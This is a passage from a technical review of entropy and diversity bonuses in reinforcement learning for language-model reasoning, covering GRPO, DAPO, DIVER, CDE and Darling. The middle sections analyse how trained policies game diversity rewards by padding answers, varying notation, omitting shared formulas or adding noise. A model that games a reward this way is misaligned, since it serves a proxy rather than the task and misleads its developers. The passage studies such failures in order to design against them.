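| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The order matches the theory exactly, but four tasks would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. The tasks also differ in the length and difficulty of their answers, among other things. In the formula for the optimum, multiplicity alone has a modest effect. With a million wrong answers, raising M from 1.5 to 15.7 raises the threshold only from 0.075 to 0.090, whereas making the answers ten times longer could cut the threshold to about a tenth. Multiplicity plausibly explains part of the pattern, but the number of possible wrong answers probably matters at least as much.

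### From collapse to explosion

When β is too large, the policy suffers entropy explosion instead of entropy collapse, and its next-token distribution becomes nearly uniform across the vocabulary. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* at β = 0.05, where entropy climbed to its upper limit.

They trace the instability to the size of the vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, can choose from 152,064 tokens at each position, and on average fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million. The gradient of the entropy is

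−Σ (1 + log π(v)) ∇π(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The factor 1 + log π(v) grows in size as π(v) approaches zero, so the bonus attaches its largest factors to the least likely tokens. Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the total. In a vocabulary of V tokens, at least V − 1/δ must have a probability below δ, and their factors add up to at least (V − 1/δ)·|1 + log δ|. For this vocabulary and δ = 0.0001, that is more than a million.

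That total describes the entropy gradient with respect to probabilities, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't the size of the actual update. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. The entropy gradient with respect to token v's logit is −π(v)(log π(v) + H), where π(v) is the token's probability and H is the entropy at that position. The factor π(v) makes this gradient tiny for each token in the tail, even though the tail dominates the gradient with respect to probabilities.

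The tail still matters because even a little probability spread over it raises entropy considerably. If a policy that is certain of the next token moves 1% of its probability to one sensible alternative, entropy rises by 0.056. If it spreads that 1% evenly over 152,000 tokens, entropy rises by 0.175, about three times as much. The bonus therefore rewards noise more than a real alternative. As the tail gains probability, its logit gradients also grow, which can speed up the shift toward the tail.

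Even a small chance of sampling a nonsense token adds up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of thousand-token answers contain at least one such token, and the policy has to continue from it. The task reward counteracts this only while enough sampled answers succeed to provide a signal. Once most groups contain no accepted answer, there is little left to bring entropy back down.

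### Stability under a majority-vote reward

Hwang and Hwang calculated when an entropy bonus prevents collapse in test-time reinforcement learning, where no verifier is available. The policy answers a problem several times, and the algorithm rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. This favours the answer the policy already gives most often, so training tends to concentrate on the initial majority answer, whether or not it is correct.

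They modelled training on one problem as a smooth movement of the policy's logits and asked which distributions are stable. With ten possible answers, groups of 16 and no division by the standard deviation, the outcome depends on β as follows:

- Below 0.363, only distributions with one leading answer are stable.
- Between 0.363 and 0.546, both a leading answer and an even spread can be stable, and the starting distribution decides which one the policy reaches.
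- Above 0.546, only an even spread is stable.

These boundaries come from exact sums over every possible group, assuming that all answers except the leading one are equally likely. They depend on the number of answers and the details of the reward. If each answer's reward is instead the probability that another sample agrees with it, the middle range runs from 0.25 to 0.311 with four possible answers and from 0.004 to 0.117 with 256. A coefficient that prevents collapse on a four-option question could therefore make every answer equally likely on an open-ended one.

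Raising the sampling temperature delays collapse in this model but doesn't prevent it. The policy divides the logits by the temperature τ before converting them to probabilities, so a higher τ makes sampling more even. If training uses the same temperature for sampling and for calculating probabilities, the scaled logits follow the same path at any τ, and their speed under the ordinary policy gradient is proportional to 1/τ².

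In the accompanying simulations, 62 of 64 runs collapsed onto the same answer across temperatures from 0.6 to 2. In one set of runs, Hwang and Hwang found that the policy, evaluated at temperature 1, put more than 99.9% of its probability on one answer after 950 steps of training at temperature 1, but after only 100 steps at temperature 2. Temperature 2 halves the gap between the logits during sampling, so the policy looks varied in training when it has already collapsed at temperature 1. The proof assumes exact average updates, but in a group of eight samples, a higher temperature can also determine whether a rare answer appears at all.

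These thresholds don't carry over from majority-vote rewards to training with a verifier. A majority-vote reward changes with the policy, and this feedback allows two different outcomes to be stable at the same β. A verifier applies the same standard throughout training, so expected reward is linear in the answer probabilities. Because entropy is concave, the objective then has a single optimum, the exp(r/β) distribution derived above. A verifier can also reward a rare correct answer over a common wrong one. Under a majority vote, an entropy bonus treats all answers alike, so it can keep less common answers from disappearing but can't change which answer is most common.

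Hwang and Hwang tested the entropy bonus in small simulations, but their language-model experiments used a bonus for rare final answers. In those experiments, the bonus's effect depended heavily on where it was added. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 128 mathematics problems, half of which started with a wrong majority answer. At a coefficient of 0.6, adding the bonus before GRPO's division kept the share of collapsed problems below 2% in all six runs. Adding it after the division, where an entropy term would go, left 62–77% collapsed, about the same as no bonus. The measured threshold for the coefficient was two to four times higher with this later placement.

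The bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0%, but it lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%. A separate model that chose the best of 32 answers scored 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it, but 60.3% when choosing from the untrained policy's answers.

### Controlling entropy without a fixed bonus

*Magistral* dropped the entropy bonus and instead raised the upper clipping limit, a technique from DAPO. In GRPO, this limit caps the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one at 1 + ε. At the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one update. A token at 90% never meets the limit, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The limit therefore slows the rise of rare tokens in successful answers. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 22 updates at ε = 0.2, compared with about 16 at ε = 0.28.

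A higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further, but only when they appear in answers with a positive advantage. The task reward therefore still determines which tokens gain, whereas an entropy bonus rewards randomness itself. In the experiment with the two datasets, the higher limit kept entropy up on mathematics but did not prevent it from falling on mathematics plus programming.

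The clipping limit also needs tuning. *Magistral* moved it between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable, and used 0.3 for a smaller model that started with much lower entropy. Hu and colleagues compared DAPO with ordinary GRPO on four models. DAPO's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.8 points higher for three models and 2.5 points lower for the fourth. DAPO changes more than the clipping limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect.

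Adjusting a setting to keep entropy stable amounts to using an entropy target. A program can do this automatically by raising β when entropy falls below the target and lowering it when entropy rises above it. The developer then doesn't have to guess β for each dataset, and the adjustments guard against both collapse and explosion. In one run, Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value and accuracy kept improving, which suggests that this approach can work. But the developer has to choose the target, and the right target may differ between tasks just as the right β does.

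Hu and colleagues tried to encourage variety across whole answers rather than individual tokens. For each prompt, their method samples eight answers normally and eight with a random seed, such as a number from 1 to 10, added to the prompt. The objective lowers entropy when the seed is present and raises it half as strongly when it is absent. In principle, each seed then leads to a distinct, high-confidence line of reasoning. Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 45.0% with GRPO to 49.1% for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, but only from 41.2% to 41.4% for a general model of the same size. The method still includes an entropy bonus with a small coefficient, so it reduces the tail problem without removing it.

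### Treating accepted and rejected answers differently

A bonus on every answer spreads probability over wrong answers as well as correct ones. Gai and colleagues propose to encourage variety only among the correct answers. Their analysis includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, with coefficient κ, and a bonus of −γ·log π₀(y), where π₀ is the base model. The bonus is large for answers the base model considers unlikely. Under these two terms, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

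π₀(y)^(1 − γ/κ) · exp(r(y)/κ).

When γ is zero, there is no bonus and the correct answers keep their base-model proportions, so common solutions gain the most probability. When γ equals κ, the base-model term drops out, leaving exp(r/κ), the optimum for a plain entropy bonus.

Suppose the base model gives one correct answer a probability of 9% and another 1%, while a million wrong answers share the other 90% equally. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the optimum is as follows.

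| Answers that receive the bonus | Probability of a correct answer | Common to rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.96% | 9 to 1 |
| All | 90.3% | 3 to 1 |
| Correct ones only | 99.99% | 3 to 1 |

Both bonuses spread probability equally evenly among the correct answers, but the bonus on all answers gives nearly 10% of the probability to wrong ones. Gai and colleagues state a theorem that for any uniform bonus, some bonus on correct answers alone does at least as well on both correctness and diversity. The theorem's diversity inequality is printed the wrong way round, judging by the paper's definition, in which lower variance means more diversity.

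The training method Differential Smoothing adds −γₚ·log π(y) to the advantage of each accepted answer and +γₙ·log π(y) to that of each rejected one, where π is the policy that produced the samples. The bonus for an accepted answer and the penalty for a rejected one both grow as the answer becomes less likely under π. The Countdown experiments set γₚ to 0.03 and γₙ to 0.01, so an accepted answer with a log-probability of −20 gains 0.6, and a rejected one with the same log-probability loses 0.2.

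The terms are added after normalisation, so the coefficients keep their size even when every answer in a group gets the same reward. The method pushes every answer up if the verifier accepts the whole group and down if it rejects the whole group, and the rarest answers get the largest push in both cases. It therefore doesn't encourage exploration on problems the policy never solves. Like a gated bonus, it also rewards rare wrong answers that pass the verifier. Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the rule as written rewards longer accepted answers more.

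Across three base models and five mathematics benchmarks, Differential Smoothing improved on GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points at pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points at pass@64. In a comparison that went up to 8,192 samples per problem, GRPO ended 3.8 points below the base model and Differential Smoothing ended 1.6 points above it. GRPO led Differential Smoothing by less than half a point between 16 and 128 samples in that comparison, although the paper claims gains at every number of samples.

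Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, introduce AsymGRPO, which treats accepted and rejected answers separately without an entropy term. If the verifier accepts a share p of the answers in a group, ordinary GRPO gives accepted answers an advantage of ((1 − p)/p)^0.5 and rejected ones −(p/(1 − p))^0.5. AsymGRPO replaces the two exponents with separate settings, u for accepted answers and v for rejected ones. When both are zero, every accepted answer gets an advantage of +1 and every rejected one −1, however hard the problem is.

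The experiments started with both exponents at zero and changed one at a time, on models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Raising u to 0.5 increases the reinforcement of rare successes on hard problems and reduces it for common successes on easy ones. Entropy stayed higher than in the reference run, accuracy improved, and fewer groups contained no accepted answer. Raising v to 0.5 reduces the penalty for failures on hard problems and increases it on easy ones. Entropy stayed lower than in the reference run, and accuracy also improved.

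Gu and colleagues suggest that the second change helps because wrong answers often share long openings with correct ones, so penalizing wrong answers heavily also makes correct ones less likely. They measured how much each update raised the log-probability of correct answers, and the gain grew as v rose from 0 to 0.5. At 0.75 the gain fell below the reference, possibly because the penalties had become too weak to reduce common errors on hard problems.

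Entropy is therefore a poor proxy for performance. Accuracy improved in both experiments, although entropy rose in one and fell in the other. Jin and colleagues also found weak and inconsistent correlations between entropy and pass@64, and an entropy penalty helped on MATH500.

Gu and colleagues also ran the reference method with an ordinary entropy bonus. The bonus raised entropy, but accuracy stayed below that of the run with u = 0.5, and the share of problems with no accepted answer hardly changed. It is unclear how well they tuned this baseline, because the paper gives coefficients of 0.002 and 0.005 for the two models in one place and a best value of 0.001 in another. The result still fits the other evidence that extra entropy helps when it comes from keeping several successful methods in use, since a uniform bonus rewards entropy whether it comes from those methods or from noise.

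## Bonuses on whole answers and how policies game them

An entropy term rewards uncertainty one token at a time, so a policy can earn this reward by adding noise. Bonuses on whole answers are meant to reward different methods, either by comparing finished solutions with each other or by scoring how unusual each one is. A policy can game these bonuses because changes in length, wording or notation can raise the diversity score computed from the text without adding a new idea. The developer therefore has to decide which answers can earn the bonus, how large it can get and when to stop applying it.

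### How DIVER scores diversity

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* is a useful main case because it tried the same bonus on different sets of answers. Its method, DIVER, adds a diversity bonus to the reward in GRPO on mathematics problems. It uses two diversity scores, both calculated within the group of answers to one prompt.

Textual diversity relies on BLEU, a measure from machine translation of how many short word sequences in one text also appear in another. For an answer yᵢ,

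TD(yᵢ) = average of 1 − BLEU(yᵢ, yⱼ) over the other answers yⱼ in the group.

Equational diversity is the share of an answer's formulas that no other answer in the group contains:

ED(yᵢ) = (formulas found only in yᵢ) / (all formulas in yᵢ).

An answer with no formulas scores zero. Neither score needs an extra model, and the bonus adds only about 5% to training time.

A policy could raise both scores without changing its method. BLEU divides the number of matching word sequences by the total number in the answer, so adding text that doesn't match lowers it. If half of an answer's sequences match another answer, BLEU is about 0.5. Doubling the answer's length with unrelated text cuts BLEU to about 0.25 and raises textual diversity from about 0.5 to 0.75.

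A policy can also game equational diversity by leaving out formulas that other answers share. An answer with ten formulas, two of them unique, scores 0.2, but it would score 1 without the eight shared ones. The software stores formulas as strings of characters, so "x + 1" and "1 + x" count as different. The score can also miss real novelty. If two answers in a group use the same rare method and write the same formulas, neither gets credit for them.

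### What the bonus achieved

Before adding a bonus, the paper tested whether diverse groups of answers are useful for training. For each problem, the policy wrote twice as many answers as the update needed. One model trained on the more diverse half and another on the less diverse half. The first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics tests and 2.6 points higher on tests in other subjects. The share of training problems it failed on every attempt was also 3.1 percentage points lower. The experiment compares two extremes, so it doesn't show that the diverse half is better than a random sample.

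The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, sampling eight answers per problem. Both DIVER and the GRPO baseline used the higher upper clipping limit from DAPO. The results below are average accuracies in percent.

| Bonus | Six mathematics tests | Three tests in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 55.2 |
| Textual diversity | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| Equational diversity | 43.0 | 56.5 |
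| Both | 43.1 | 58.8 |

On four other models, the gain in mathematics was between 1.3 and 1.7 points. Pass@32 on AIME 2025 rose from 42.2% to 48.9%, averaged over three runs. With 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, DIVER reached 86.7%, compared with 80.0% for the untrained model and 76.7% for the baseline. AIME has 30 problems, so these are 26, 24 and 23 problems solved. DIVER scored higher on most tests, but the differences are small.

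The pass@k results outside mathematics are less reliable because the paper's table lists identical scores for the untrained model and the GRPO baseline on all three tests at every k from 2 to 32. This is presumably a copying error.

### Which answers should earn the bonus

DIVER's paper compared four versions of the bonus:

- Only accepted answers earn it.
- All answers earn it.
- Only rejected answers earn it.
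- All answers earn it, with a penalty on length.

Giving the bonus to all answers, or only to rejected ones, made answers far longer and sharply reduced test accuracy. The length penalty limited this growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Only the gated version, which gives the bonus only to accepted answers, kept both length and accuracy under control. The paper shows these results as training curves, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

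*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* explains the failure by saying that diversity is much easier to earn than correctness, especially on hard problems. That is plausible, but the failure is still surprising because the bonus is so small. The paper's standard settings cap the diversity score at 0.65 and multiply it by λ = 0.1, so the bonus is at most 0.065. If the comparison used those settings, a correct answer earned at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.065, so a policy that maximised average reward would have had little reason to give up correctness.

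GRPO's normalisation may explain this. When the verifier rejects every answer in a group, the bonus weight λ cancels, and the most diverse wrong answers get large positive advantages. Padding is then reinforced as strongly as a correct answer would be in another group. The effect grows as the policy gets worse, because more groups contain no accepted answer. A gate that limits the bonus to accepted answers breaks this cycle, because every answer in such a group gets zero reward.

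This would also explain why the length penalty didn't restore accuracy. The penalty reduces the gain from padding, but a policy can still raise its score through odd wording or unusual notation. In a group with no accepted answer, the update would still reward those changes, regardless of how close each attempt came to being right.

The gate doesn't prevent padding in accepted answers, since an irrelevant paragraph after a correct solution still raises textual diversity. The cap limits the gain from padding, because the bonus stops growing once the diversity score reaches 0.65. With λ = 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.065, which is too small to give an ordinary accepted answer a negative advantage in a group of eight with at least one failure.

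However, the cap may also remove differences that the bonus is meant to reward. DIVER's answers to test questions averaged 0.70 on textual diversity, above the cap. If training scores were similar, a bonus based on textual diversity alone would have treated many accepted answers as equally diverse.

### Why DIVER's guarantee does not apply

The paper also claims that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged at any constant λ. It bases this claim on potential-based reward shaping, an older technique for adding guidance to a sparse reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the failure that motivated this technique. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. It rode in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly, instead of going to the goal.

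Potential-based shaping prevents this by assigning a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s. A step from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less. If γ is 1, a step to a state with a higher potential earns a reward, and the step back costs the same amount, so a circle earns nothing overall. For an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel:

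F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1) F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the policy, so it can't affect which policy is best, but the final potential Φ(s_T) can because different policies end in different states. The guarantee therefore requires the potential to be zero at the end of every episode.

In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain that the condition is needed because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. The condition also covers episodes that stop at a step limit, which for a language model means answers cut off at the maximum length.

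In DIVER, a state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and its potential is the diversity score d. The prompt alone has d = 0, so the sum reduces to γ^T d(y), where y is the finished answer. The paper presents this as an advantage, because the software only has to score complete answers. But the guarantee requires the final potential, d(y), to be zero. Setting it to zero would make every answer's total bonus zero, so the method would have no effect.

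Suppose λ = 2, γ = 1, and the policy can write one of two answers with fixed diversity scores.

| Answer | Task reward | d | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

With these scores, the policy that maximizes the total reward always gives the wrong answer when the weight λ exceeds 1.25, even though always giving the correct answer maximizes the task reward. At the paper's λ of 0.1, the correct answer has a higher total than the wrong one (1.01 versus 0.09), but only because the weight is small.

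The error in the proof comes at the last step of an answer. The proof subtracts λd from each state's value under the task reward (the best total reward still obtainable from that state) and shows that the result satisfies the standard equation for values under the new reward. But a finished answer has no rewards left to earn, so its value must be zero under both rewards, and the proof's formula gives −λd(y).

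Even with a final potential of zero, an answer's diversity score would still depend on the other answers in its group, and therefore on the policy that wrote them. Bahrpeyma notes that when a potential depends on the learner's current policy, the best policy for the original task isn't guaranteed to stay the same.

The gate is what protects the task, though the paper introduces it only as a simple precaution. In the example, it cuts the wrong answer's total from 1.8 to zero and leaves the correct answer at 1.2. The correct answer would also win at any other positive λ, because the wrong one always earns zero. The gate can still favour a less reliable method over a more reliable one, and it passes on any mistakes the verifier makes. The invariance theorem treats accepted and rejected answers alike, but in the four-way comparison, training went badly whenever rejected answers could earn the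 bonus, which also fits the view that the gate protects the task.

### Rewarding surprise under the current policy

CDE scores each answer by how unlikely the policy itself considered it. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, define the bonus as the average surprise of an answer's T tokens,

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token),

and combine it with the task reward r as

R = r + ω · min(|r|/κ, αB).

Here ω is a weight that changes during training, α scales the surprise, and κ sets the cap. They used α = 1 and κ = 3, so the bonus is at most a third the size of the task reward before it is multiplied by ω.

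If wrong answers received a reward of 0, this cap would prevent them from getting any bonus. CDE's analysis, however, uses rewards of 1 and −1, so |r| is 1 in both cases and wrong answers can get the bonus too. If ω is 1, correct answers receive between 1 and 1.33, and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67, so the bonus for surprise can't raise a wrong answer's reward above that of a correct one in the same group.

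Dai and colleagues want wrong answers to earn the bonus because the bonus gives the lowest reward to the errors the policy is most confident about. They prove that, in a simplified update, a high-confidence error loses more relative probability than a low-confidence one. In their training runs with ordinary GRPO, correct answers began with lower perplexity than wrong ones, but this difference disappeared as training went on. With the bonus, the difference lasted, so the policy's confidence remained a guide to whether its answer was right.

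The cap is much less useful when every answer in the group is wrong. Suppose seven wrong answers have an average surprise of 0.2 and the eighth, which is incoherent, has 3. The cap reduces the eighth answer's bonus to 0.33. GRPO then gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, the same values as for a single correct answer in a group of eight. Neither κ nor ω changes these advantages, as long as ω is above zero and the constant in the denominator is negligible. Removing the bonus later in training stops the effect, and any group with at least one correct answer counteracts it.

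A surprise bonus also rewards randomness that the policy already predicts correctly. At any position, the average surprise of the sampled token equals the entropy of the next-token distribution. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between two equally good words at one position in ten, and is certain everywhere else. Its average surprise is 0.1 × ln 2, or about 0.07, which is a fifth of the cap. The policy already assigns the correct probability to each word, so another sample adds no information, but the policy keeps earning the bonus.

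Dai and colleagues also tested a bonus that should fade as the policy gathers experience. They used proximal policy optimisation, in which a second network predicts the reward, and gave this network several outputs, called heads. The bonus at each token is the standard deviation of the heads' predictions. In the main runs with 8 or 16 heads, they trained each head on a different random half of the data. With 2 or 4 heads, they trained every head on all of it. For a harmless random choice between synonyms, the heads' predictions should converge and the bonus should disappear. Incoherent text may receive the bonus at first, until the heads have been trained on enough failed examples of it.

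The average disagreement fell steadily during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on unfamiliar questions. Both results support using disagreement to measure what the policy has not yet explored, although they don't directly test the synonym case.

Both bonuses produced modest gains for a 4-billion-parameter model on four mathematics tests. Under GRPO, the perplexity bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%, and pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 41.9% to 48.5%. Under proximal policy optimisation, average accuracy was 46.5% with no bonus and 47.7% with the perplexity bonus. With the other bonus, it was 46.6% using two heads and 48.6% using 16.

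### Rewarding surprise under a frozen model

Surprise measured under the current policy changes during training, because an answer becomes less surprising as the policy learns to write it. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) instead measures surprise with a frozen copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning. Only answers that the verifier accepts can earn the bonus.

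They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with no mathematics problems in either the supervised training or the reinforcement learning, and then tested it on mathematics. The results below are from OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad problems.

| Stage | Pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After supervised training on puzzle solutions | 23% |
| After reinforcement learning without the bonus | 29% |
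| After reinforcement learning with the bonus | 36% |

The last two rows start from the same supervised model and differ by seven problems, part of which could be sampling variation. The gain from the bonus was modest at pass@1 and grew with the number of attempts, as expected if the bonus preserved alternative methods.

Maniparambil and colleagues also trained a classifier to label short passages of the reasoning by role, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. Reinforcement learning without the bonus reduced hypotheses on the olympiad problems from 2.0 to 0.6 per answer and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, both stayed closer to their earlier levels. This is better evidence of varied reasoning than a high surprise score would be, because the training didn't reward those labels directly.

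A policy can also game a novelty score computed with a frozen reference model. If the policy learned to write every correct solution in a peculiar style to which the frozen model assigns low probability, each answer would keep earning a high score, even if all of them used the same method. A score based on the current policy would fall as the style became common, and comparing answers within the group would show that they were alike.

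The gate stops the policy from earning the bonus with text so strange that it ruins the solution, but it permits a strange style that leaves the solution correct. Normalisation within the group limits the damage, because once every accepted answer has that style, the novelty score no longer separates them and the bonus stops reinforcing the style. But nothing then pushes the policy back towards variety, so the frozen model seems better suited to preserving old habits of reasoning than to keeping new answers different from each other.

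### When a high diversity score is misleading

The DIVER paper checks whether diversity scores follow accuracy by calculating several scores on the test answers of four trained models. In the table, a separate text encoder measures similarity, and a lower value means more diversity. Entropy-RL is a method for slowing entropy collapse, and pass@k training uses pass@k as the reward.

| Training method | Textual diversity | Equational diversity | Similarity | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
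|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, higher clipping limit | 0.805 | 0.575 | 0.841 | 40.7% | 57.4% |
| DIVER | 0.702 | 0.477 | 0.881 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Entropy-RL | 0.549 | 0.294 | 0.954 | 41.8% | 58.0% |
| Pass@k training | 0.441 | 0.200 | 0.967 | 41.5% | 56.3% |

The most diverse answers came from the GRPO baseline, which had no diversity bonus and the lowest pass@1. The methods rank in the same order on all three diversity measures, so none of these policies raised one measure while another fell. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* takes this agreement as evidence that its scores capture differences in meaning and not only in wording. They may well do so, but wrong answers also differ in meaning. There are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so a policy that makes more errors can easily look more diverse. The baseline's entropy also rose late in training,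 which fits that explanation.

The agreement among the measures is also weak evidence that they would still agree under strong pressure to raise one of them. Only DIVER trained on textual and equational diversity, and its gate and cap kept that pressure low. A policy that could earn an unlimited bonus for unique formulas might change its notation each time while using the same method. Equational diversity could then approach 1 while the answers stayed about as similar in meaning.

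A policy is more likely to game a bonus that measures only part of an answer. The paper tested bonuses calculated from the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of answers that typically ran to 1,600–1,800 tokens. These shorter windows lowered both accuracy and entropy compared with scoring the whole answer. One possible reason is that a policy can earn the bonus by varying its opening and then continuing the same way each time.

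Diversity scores can also be uninformative because they fail to distinguish between answers. Before settling on surprise, Dai and colleagues tried counting how often the policy had produced similar answers. They converted the model's internal vector for each answer into a short code and gave a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n was the number of answers so far with that code. Most answers fell into the same few codes or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely separated different lines of reasoning. In a group with equal task rewards, GRPO would then enlarge the small remaining differences in the bonus, whether or not they were meaningful.

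### Published weights, caps and schedules

The published settings differ widely, partly because the scores have different scales. The table also includes DSDR, which uses gated bonuses based on meaning and formulas.

| Bonus | Answers that earn it | Weight and cap | Schedule and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | Accepted | λ = 0.1, score capped at 0.65 | λ falls gradually; accuracy was similar across several values of λ |
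| CDE, perplexity | All | α = 1, capped at 1/3 of the reward's size | Full weight at first, then removed; best of four schedules |
| CDE, disagreement | All | α = 0.5, capped at 1/3 of the advantage's size | Constant weight; 2, 4, 8 and 16 heads compared |
| DSDR | Accepted | λ = 0.001, score clipped at a maximum | 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 compared; the smallest did best |

DIVER takes its stable results across values of λ as a sign that the method needs little tuning. Another explanation is that λ cancels in groups where the verifier accepts every answer, so a sweep over λ mainly tests the bonus's effect in mixed groups. The largest λ values reduced accuracy slightly, which fits the earlier result that a large gated bonus can penalise ordinary accepted answers.

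Decay schedules are meant to encourage exploration early and let the policy concentrate on its best methods later. Dai and colleagues compared four schedules for the weight ω on the perplexity bonus.

| Schedule for the bonus | Average accuracy | Pass@16 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% | 41.9% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% | 39.0% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% | 40.4% |
| Cosine decay | 49.7% | 44.9% |
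| Full weight, then removed abruptly | 50.6% | 48.5% |

On average, a constant bonus did no better than no bonus, and it lowered pass@16 on all three tests where that was reported. The policy's entropy also kept fluctuating. These differences are small and come from a single model, and the paper's two tables differ by about two points on pass@16 for what appears to be the same run on AIME 2025. Still, the evidence supports stopping the bonus more strongly than it supports any particular curve.

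Dai and colleagues argue that linear and cosine decay did worse because they weakened the bonus too early. They may instead have done worse because they weakened it too little, since GRPO's normalisation can largely cancel a gradual decay in some groups. In the earlier example of a group with equal task rewards, cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the advantages only from 99% to 91% of their full size. Abrupt removal sets the weight to zero, which ends the bonus in every group. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the successful schedule both kept the early bonus strong and removed it completely.

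The same problem affects DIVER's gradual reduction of λ. As the policy improves, the verifier accepts every answer in more groups, and in those groups a smaller λ makes little difference. The bonus can therefore account for a growing share of the updates even as λ falls. A developer who wants the bonus's influence to decline gradually could normalise the task reward and the bonus separately, as GDPO does, or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

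## Diversity bonuses with preference rewards

A gated bonus depends on a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. A preference model instead gives each answer a score. No particular score separates right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who wants to deny the bonus to poor answers has to choose a cut-off, and errors in the scores will put some answers on the wrong side of it. The scale of the scores also matters, because it determines how much quality a policy can give up for variety and still increase its total reward.

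### One bonus weight on two reward scales

Suppose an ordinary answer has a preference score of 2.0 and a diversity score of 0, while a novel answer has a preference score of 1.6 and a diversity score of 1. The developer adds the diversity score to the preference score with a weight of λ = 1. A second reward model ranks answers identically but gives scores ten times as large.

| Reward scale | Ordinary answer | Novel answer | Higher total |
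|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 | Novel |
| Ten times larger | 20 + 0 = 20 | 16 + 1 = 17 | Ordinary |

GRPO doesn't correct this, because it normalises the totals and so can't change which answer has the higher one.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, when two scores differ by 1 on the original scale, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A full diversity bonus can therefore make up for the lower score of an answer that loses 73% of comparisons. On the larger scale, a difference of 1 is equivalent to 0.1 on the original scale, so the same bonus can only make up for the lower score of an answer that loses up to 52.5% of comparisons.

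A developer can standardise the two rewards separately within each group, as GDPO does. A given λ then means roughly the same thing across reward models, but the trade-off between quality and variety changes from prompt to prompt. If eight answers are almost equally good, standardising makes the tiny differences in their scores, many of which are errors, as large as the differences in a group with both good and bad answers.

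### How Darling combines quality and meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, avoid choosing λ by multiplying the two scores. Their method, Darling, works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt.
2. A trained classifier compares the answers in pairs and groups those with the same meaning.
3. Each answer's diversity score is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.
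4. The algorithm multiplies this score by the answer's quality score from a reward model.
5. It subtracts the group's mean product to get the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation.

For writing and conversation, the classifier was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers judged by people and matched human judgements on 78% of the pairs held out for testing. For mathematics, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled whether two solutions used different strategies. A second classifier trained on those labels matched them 89% of the time.

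Suppose three of four answers tell the same joke and have a quality score of 3, while the fourth tells a different joke and has a quality score of 2. Each repeated joke has a diversity score of 1/3, and the different one has a score of 1. Multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the advantages are −0.25 for each repeated joke and +0.75 for the different one. With quality alone, the advantages would be +0.25 and −0.75.

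The advantage of the second joke shrinks as it becomes more common. If the policy tells only these two jokes, and tells the better one with probability p, their expected diversity scores are 1 − p and p. The rewards balance when 3(1 − p) = 2p, which gives p = 60%. Darling would push the policy towards telling the better joke 60% of the time, if nothing else in the objective affected the balance.

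This balance depends on the reward model's zero point. Adding 10 to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry preferences unchanged, because they depend only on differences. But the jokes now score 13 and 12, which moves the balance to 52%. Subtracting 4 from the original scores instead gives −1 and −2. Diversity then makes a negative reward more negative, so the method discourages variety. If the policy already tells the better joke more than a third of the time, the method pushes it towards telling only that joke. If it tells the better joke less often than that, the method pushes it towards telling only the worse one.

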